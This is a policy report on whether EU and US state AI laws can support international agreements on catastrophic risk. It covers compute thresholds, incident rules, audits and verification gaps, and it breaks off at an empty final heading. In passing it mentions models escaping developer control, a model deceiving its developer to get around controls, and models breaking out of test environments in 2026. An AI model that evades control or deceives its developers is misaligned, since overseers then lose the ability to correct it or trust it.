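# National AI rules and whether they can support international agreements on catastrophic risk

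## What an international agreement needs from national law

Governments regulate the most capable AI models in different ways. The European Union (EU) has a binding law and a central body to enforce it. California and a few other US states require large developers to publish safety plans, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary tests. China registers and reviews AI services before launch. Many other countries have light laws or none.

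National AI rules apply only within a country's borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI products, misuse and accidents cross those borders, so a state that regulates alone may fail to manage the risks even on its own territory. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states may also refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Researchers have therefore proposed a range of international agreements. Most of those reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate the development of very large models. Private companies build most of these models but do not sign treaties, so an agreement would have to reach them through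 national law.

### The models, the danger and the yardstick

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The definition is meant to change as models improve, so a model that led the field two years ago is no longer frontier AI.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from AI, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Each law sets its own threshold. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*) sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping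 the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents.

Neither idea lets a company know in advance whether a law applies to it. Lawmakers mostly use training compute for that, meaning the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders such as the data centre's owner may be able to check it. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms.

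For large language models the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

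6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is just above California's threshold of 10^26 and ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A regulator can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, 30,000 H100s need about 98 days to perform 10^26 operations. A regulator with both the model's design and the data centre's logs can compare the two results.

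Erben and colleagues tested the approximation on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose design Meta published. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Estimates differ more when people make different choices about what to count. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and the formula counts only those. If a tenth of the trillion parameters in the example were active, the result would fall to about 10^25. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute they spend on generating private synthetic training data, even data they later discard, but lets them leave out the compute behind a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. It also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 1.02 × 10^26 for a run that used 0.8 × 10^26. Two governments with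 different counting rules could therefore disagree about whether the same model crosses a treaty threshold, even if both are honest.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The research group Epoch AI dates the first model in its records above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, and it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best when they pick out the top 10 to 20 models, so a fixed one soon covers too many. It also misses other models, because better methods achieve the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Newer models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when people use them, which training compute does not measure. Training compute is still probably the best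 available filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A public authority or prosecutor enforces it, and courts settle disputes. SB 53 is a statute, and the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, has the same force.

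An executive body makes agency rules under limited power given to it by the legislature. These rules bind companies just as the statute does, provided the agency stays within that power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adopt such rules as "implementing acts", and its AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Agencies also publish guidance, which only explains how they interpret the law. The Commission's guidelines on compute are an example. *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (CADE, 2025) describes them as a practical framework without binding force.

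Expert committees write technical standards, and two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI. Nobody enforces a standard directly, and it has legal weight only when a law refers to it. According to the European Commission, a developer that follows a "harmonised standard" under the AI Act is legally presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. Until such standards exist, companies can follow a code of practice, which helps them show that they comply but does not give them that presumption.

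Companies write their own voluntary commitments, sometimes together with a government, and can withdraw them. Employees, customers and journalists may object, but a regulator usually has nothing to enforce. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, frontier AI governance rested largely on such commitments before SB 53.

The categories mix in practice. SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish a safety framework that states which dangers the developer tests for, the level at which it acts, and what it then does. The statute also requires the developer to comply with its framework, so the state enforces rules that the company wrote. A foreign government could learn from the statute that the duty exists, but would have to read each company's framework to learn what the duty involves. A company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and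 a justification within 30 days.

### From treaty to company

A treaty might require its parties to prevent anyone from training a model above 10^26 FLOP without a prior safety evaluation. It would bind the states that joined, but companies in those states would normally have no duty to comply until their governments passed national laws, called implementing legislation, that imposed one. This legislation has to specify who must submit what and when, name an authority with staff able to judge an evaluation, and set penalties that deter firms for which a fine may cost less than a delay.

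*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report for the US Congress, explains that international law generally lets each state choose how to carry out an agreement. But international law does not excuse a state that does nothing. If its legislature never passes the laws needed, the state may be in breach of its obligations to the other parties even though its companies have broken no law.

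In U.S. domestic law, a "treaty" is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved and the president has ratified. Presidents more often use non-binding instruments or executive agreements, some of which Congress approves by the normal legislative process. Even a treaty may be "non-self-executing", meaning that courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was binding on the United States internationally but was not enforceable law in Texas. Lower courts have suggested that treaty provisions that create crimes or spend public money always need an act of Congress. A treaty that required criminal penalties and a funded inspectorate would therefore very likely need approval by two-thirds of the Senate and then a law passed by both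 houses.

Congress would at least have broad power to act. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress may implement a valid treaty even on matters the Constitution might otherwise reserve to the states. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court did not overturn that holding, but it read the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty narrowly, so that it did not cover a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's mailbox. Courts might also narrowly read a loosely worded AI law where it touches matters that the states usually police.

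The EU can join agreements in its own name. Article 216 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* allows this where, among other grounds, an agreement is necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives or is likely to affect its common rules. The agreement then binds the EU's institutions and all its member states, and the Council of the EU's *International agreements* page describes such agreements as an integral part of EU law. The European Parliament's role in concluding them follows its law-making powers (Mańko, 2024, *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*). Where an agreement goes beyond the EU's powers, the EU and its member states usually both join it, in what is called a "mixed agreement". Odermatt treats this practice as a solution to the EU's "incomplete" powers. National security remains with the member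 states, so an agreement that covered military AI would probably be mixed, which is slower.

China's central government, the State Council, concludes treaties, and the national legislature ratifies and abrogates certain important ones, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022). The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law reports that when a treaty differs from existing Chinese law, the state must adopt legislative or administrative measures to reconcile them. The American position is similar, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what form China's measures take. In *China's Foreign Relations Law* (2023), Rudolf found that the law created significant uncertainty about how China applies and implements treaties.

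### Six questions to put to each country's rules

A treaty partner needs to know more than whether the other side has a law. The six questions here organize what it would need to find out. The list is specific to this report and does not appear in any treaty or statute.

1. Coverage: does the law reach all relevant developers and models, including internal deployment and the state's own projects? Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model can escape control before anyone sells it. Yet Article 3(63) of the AI Act leaves out models that serve only research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. SB 53 does address internal use, but excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. Under a treaty with a gap of that second kind,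 a government could stop its companies and carry on the same work in a state laboratory.

2. Information: does the state learn of training runs, capabilities and incidents? Much depends on when. A report that arrives with the finished product is no help to a partner who wanted a say before training began. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main training run. SB 53 works on a later clock: large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risk, by default every three months, and developers report critical incidents within 15 days of discovery.

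3. Inspection: can the state check what companies tell it? Baker and colleagues split the job in two. An inspector has to confirm that declared uses of computing power are what the company says they are, and also that no undeclared uses exist. Testing a model that a company has handed over serves the first purpose and does almost nothing for the second, which requires knowing where the large data centres are and what runs in them. A partner will worry most about the undeclared ones, since a deliberate violator would hardly report itself.

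4. Power to stop: can the state forbid or halt training or release? Fines punish a company afterwards, and a catastrophe may leave little to put right. The European Commission can require a company to recall a model from the market, which is a real power over products but weak against a model whose files anyone has already downloaded. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend goes further back in the process. It would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development itself.

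5. Durability: how easily can someone undo the rule? A company can drop a voluntary commitment overnight. A president can cancel a predecessor's order, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order requiring reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A statute lasts longer, although Congress can repeal implementing legislation like any other law, as Mulligan notes. A partner that has held back its own companies in exchange pays for each reversal. At the same time the technical details must be easy to change, or the compute threshold will be out of date within a couple of years. The best arrangement is probably a statute that is hard to repeal and an agency that may adjust the numbers.

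6. Visibility: can other states see whether the rule is being followed? This is where national enforcement meets verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. A regulator may know a great deal and be unable to share it. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's public records law, and the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and public security. These protections have good reasons behind them, since the same files could help a rival or a thief. Baker and colleagues describe ways to confirm compliance without exposing models or code, but many of the technologies still had to be built or tested when they wrote. Until they work, a foreign government has to rely on published documents, whistleblowers and its own intelligence services.

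## The European Union: the AI Act and its first enforcement

The EU's rules on frontier AI cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules against model developers only since 2 August 2026, so there are just a few months of enforcement to judge.

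The AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. "High-risk" systems, for example software that screens job applicants, will have to meet detailed requirements. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry a label. Most other AI systems face no new duties. A separate chapter, the most important one for catastrophic risk, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into chatbots, agents and other products.

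### Which models the Act covers

The chapter's duties fall on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. European Commission guidance confirms that they apply wherever the company is based. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

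The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, the Commission should often hear of a model before training ends.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk. It may consider the results of capability tests, the number of users, how well the model scales and which tools it can use. It can change the threshold without a new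 statute, through a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block.

The AI Act covers only some internal deployment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules apply to a model that a company uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company uses only to speed up its own research might not be covered. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend to models still in testing. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until August 2027.

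### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation on how it built and tested the model. The AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build products on the model receive a version of it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

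For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, the first of which stand in RGPD's *Article 55*, an online copy of the text. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
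3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The second duty covers a model's development. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that these obligations run from the start of a model's large pre-training run, when it learns from most of its data, until its retirement.

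Article 55 does not define an unacceptable risk, set a number of days for "undue delay" or specify who should do the testing.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Companies choose whether to sign it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

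A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with risk levels set out in the framework. It adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria it sets itself, and it should not proceed if it cannot reduce the risk that far. By the time it releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report with its evidence and its reasons for proceeding.

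The signatory must also decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this commitment, lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety teams that depend on other departments for compute would presumably gain most from the computing power requirement.

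For serious incidents, the Code sets deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from the company's systems | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
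| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Without these limits, a company's lawyers might interpret "without undue delay" as allowing much more time. Five days is still a long time when a model has been stolen, since a thief can copy the files in hours.

The Code also requires outside testing, which CSIS notes the Act does not. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own staff. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The company first decides whether it meets either condition, so the value of the requirement depends on how often the AI Office challenges that decision.

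Most relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. A provider that doesn't sign still has all the duties in the Act, and under *Article 55* it must demonstrate another adequate way of meeting them. Signing has a further small advantage because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

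### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It now has four main powers to do so.

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

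Under *Article 92* the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information received under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

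Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments there to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

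Under the Act's wording, the Commission can demand mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", whereas restriction and recall need only be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the harshest measure could therefore also be the fastest. In practice, the Commission would have to defend a recall in court as proportionate, which is easier after an evaluation. A recall would also affect only the EU market, so the company could continue to train the model and sell it elsewhere.

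*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure it was asked to take. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

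### The first information requests

The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Reports give different dates because they describe different events. The Office sent the requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, disclosed the requests in an interview with Euractiv on 26 August. She posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August, which probably explains why some accounts give 29 August. The Commission publicly confirmed them on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

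*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, but most were probably not asked about catastrophic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and targeted developers that had not published their training-data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received the separate questions on safety and security.

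Those questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leading US companies were among them.

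The choice of recipients fits the AI Office's stated approach, which is to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. Dialogue has had mixed results. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory training-data summary. Formal requests put more pressure on such companies, because the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one and then a fine.

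AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about specific incidents. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a provider, ordered an evaluation or restricted a model by late November 2026.

### The institutions

The AI Office handles most of the supervision of AI models. Before its powers took effect, it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the two counts cover roughly the same jobs, which they may not, the Office would need to quadruple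 its safety staff to reach 160.

The AI Office gets outside help from a Scientific Panel and from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The panel's 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model and can ask the Commission to request information for their own work. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model months earlier, before the Commission could demand anything, so some of the EU's testing of the most capable models began with a company's consent.

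Two other bodies mainly advise. The AI Board brings together the member states, and the Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society. The Forum held only its second meeting in November 2026, when it elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, as opposed to models, and many governments were slow to set up these authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, takes the figure from the European Parliament's think tank. The delay matters less for frontier AI because the Commission supervises the models directly. It would matter more for an international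 agreement that relied on the same national authorities.

### Exclusions, amendments and secrecy

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a general-purpose model sold to the public if an army also buys it, but not a system built only for that army. A treaty partner worried about military AI would therefore learn very little about it from the Act.

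The Act has already proved easier to change than its status as an EU regulation might suggest. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, they entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and finds that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

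The rules for general-purpose models and the Commission's powers over them remained in place, but the EU took about eight months to postpone a central part of the Act. A majority of member states and of the European Parliament could weaken the model rules just as quickly if the Commission proposed it.

Other governments can see only part of how the system works. Member states hear about enforcement through the AI Board. Countries outside the EU can read the Act, the Code, the training-data summaries and whatever companies publish of their safety frameworks. Companies send the AI Office reports explaining why they considered a model safe enough to release, and the Office must keep those reports confidential.

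### Checking what companies declare

Almost everything the AI Office knows about a model comes from its provider. The provider estimates the model's training compute, notifies the Commission, runs most of the tests, writes the report and decides whether an event was a serious incident. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and another channel for companies that build products on providers' models. These may expose a false statement, but only if someone who knows about it comes forward.

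In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on compute use and evaluation results. They also ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market.

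The Commission considers its powers sufficient. Soares reports that after several companies' models broke out of test environments in 2026, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks even market restrictions have limits, since a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model.

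For released models, Benifei's view seems closest to the evidence. Article 92 would allow the Commission to repeat a company's tests and compare the results, if it has people who can run them. Compute is harder to check. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act, unlike the EU's laws on large online platforms, gives the Commission no direct power to interview a model provider's staff or inspect its premises. The exception is when the Commission takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority, as it can for products such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Even then, inspectors would be examining a product on sale in the EU, while its model may have been trained in a data centre in Texas.

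## California, New York and Illinois: state laws on frontier AI

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so the binding rules for the companies that build most of it come from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Under all three laws, a large developer writes its own safety framework and the state can hold the company to it.

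### What the legislatures dropped

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to put in place, before training began, a way to shut the model down completely. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model, assess whether the customer meant to do so, and be able to cut the customer off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the milder successor. Another firm, Steptoe, notes that the law leaves out earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and third-party audits.

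The duties on computing clusters may have been the bigger loss for an international agreement. They would have given California a source besides the developer for information about large training runs. A company hiding a run from the state would also have had to hide it from its cloud provider or persuade the provider to lie.

New York's bill changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState summarizes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments with lawmakers. The amended text, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows SB 53 and does not include the prohibition.

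### Who is covered

The three statutes share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer".

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write a safety framework, and only they face the statute's civil penalty. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales could therefore train a model above the compute threshold without publishing a framework. The states also lack the European Commission's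 power to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lost share value does not count as damage, so a market crash caused by an AI model would qualify only if it also destroyed other kinds of property. California's law, SB 53, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could exempt some military work.

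The main differences are in the dates, deadlines and authorities.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
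| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

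Law firms describe the three state laws differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common template in all three. The second description seems more accurate, since long passages are identical. A company that complies with the Illinois law from 2028 will already meet most of the other two states' requirements.

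### How a company's own plan becomes binding

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include the capability levels at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at those levels, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of internal deployment. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The state's attorney general can sue a company that departs from its framework.

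The statutes let each company decide what to do about these topics. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model that might help someone make a pathogen, and another promises only to "consider" outside testing. If both release such a model after internal tests alone, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to promise less next time. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* slightly reduces this incentive, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. New York's new office can also write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The EU's Code of Practice may help too, since a company that has signed it must already write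 a fuller framework for the AI Office.

A company has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so it could apparently relax a rule, release a model and justify the change almost a month later.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The EU can fine such a company up to 3% of its revenue. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably deter these companies more than the state fines do.

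### What the states learn, and from whom

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model only if this results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose most dangerous model was stolen might therefore have nothing to report under this definition if nobody had been hurt yet. Signatories of the EU's Code have to report such a theft within five days.

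The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a company might argue that it did not discover the incident until its investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes that argument harder to make.

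None of the three laws requires a company to announce that a training run has begun. All three do require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal deployment, a rule New York and Illinois copied from California's SB 53. Under California's law, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, while New York's office has to agree to the change.

Whistleblowers are the main check on this reporting. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports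 through it monthly updates. If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The whistleblower provisions also define an incident more broadly than the reporting rules do, including theft of a model that causes only property damage.

Illinois has whistleblower protections similar to California's, but without the rule on proof. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there depend on general labour law. The AI-specific rules in California and Illinois don't mention disclosures to foreign governments or international bodies, so an engineer who told a treaty inspectorate about a hidden training run would need other legal protection.

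Official channels to other countries are limited too. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their legislature, their governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which does not exclude foreign regulators, although lawmakers probably meant American agencies.

### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to bring in an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor, competent in frontier model safety, every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

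The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

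The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework sets a weak standard for biological risk and the company meets it, the auditor can confirm that the company complied, and the law does not require the auditor to test the model. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits. Even when the Attorney General asks for the report, the company may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Still, from 2028 an outside auditor will compare the company's internal records with its public promises, which neither California nor New York requires.

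Illinois passed the bill with little resistance from the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald, although the Trump administration opposed state AI laws. The companies may have supported it partly because the audit takes a company some money and time but cannot by itself delay a release.

### No power to license, test or halt

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the statutes give the authorities no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. These registers would give a treaty partner a useful public list of large developers, but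 not of their models or training runs.

The three statutes also give officials no right to test a model or enter a data centre. The only sanctions for breaking the safety duties are financial penalties, which an attorney general must seek in court. A company that found its own model unacceptably dangerous could still release it if its framework allowed the release and its public statements were accurate.

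A state could not sign an AI treaty, since the US Constitution reserves treaties to the federal government. Foreign governments would have to negotiate with the federal government about rules that officials in California, New York and Illinois enforce. Congress could override those rules, and there have been several federal proposals to do so. California's SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

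### Enforcement so far

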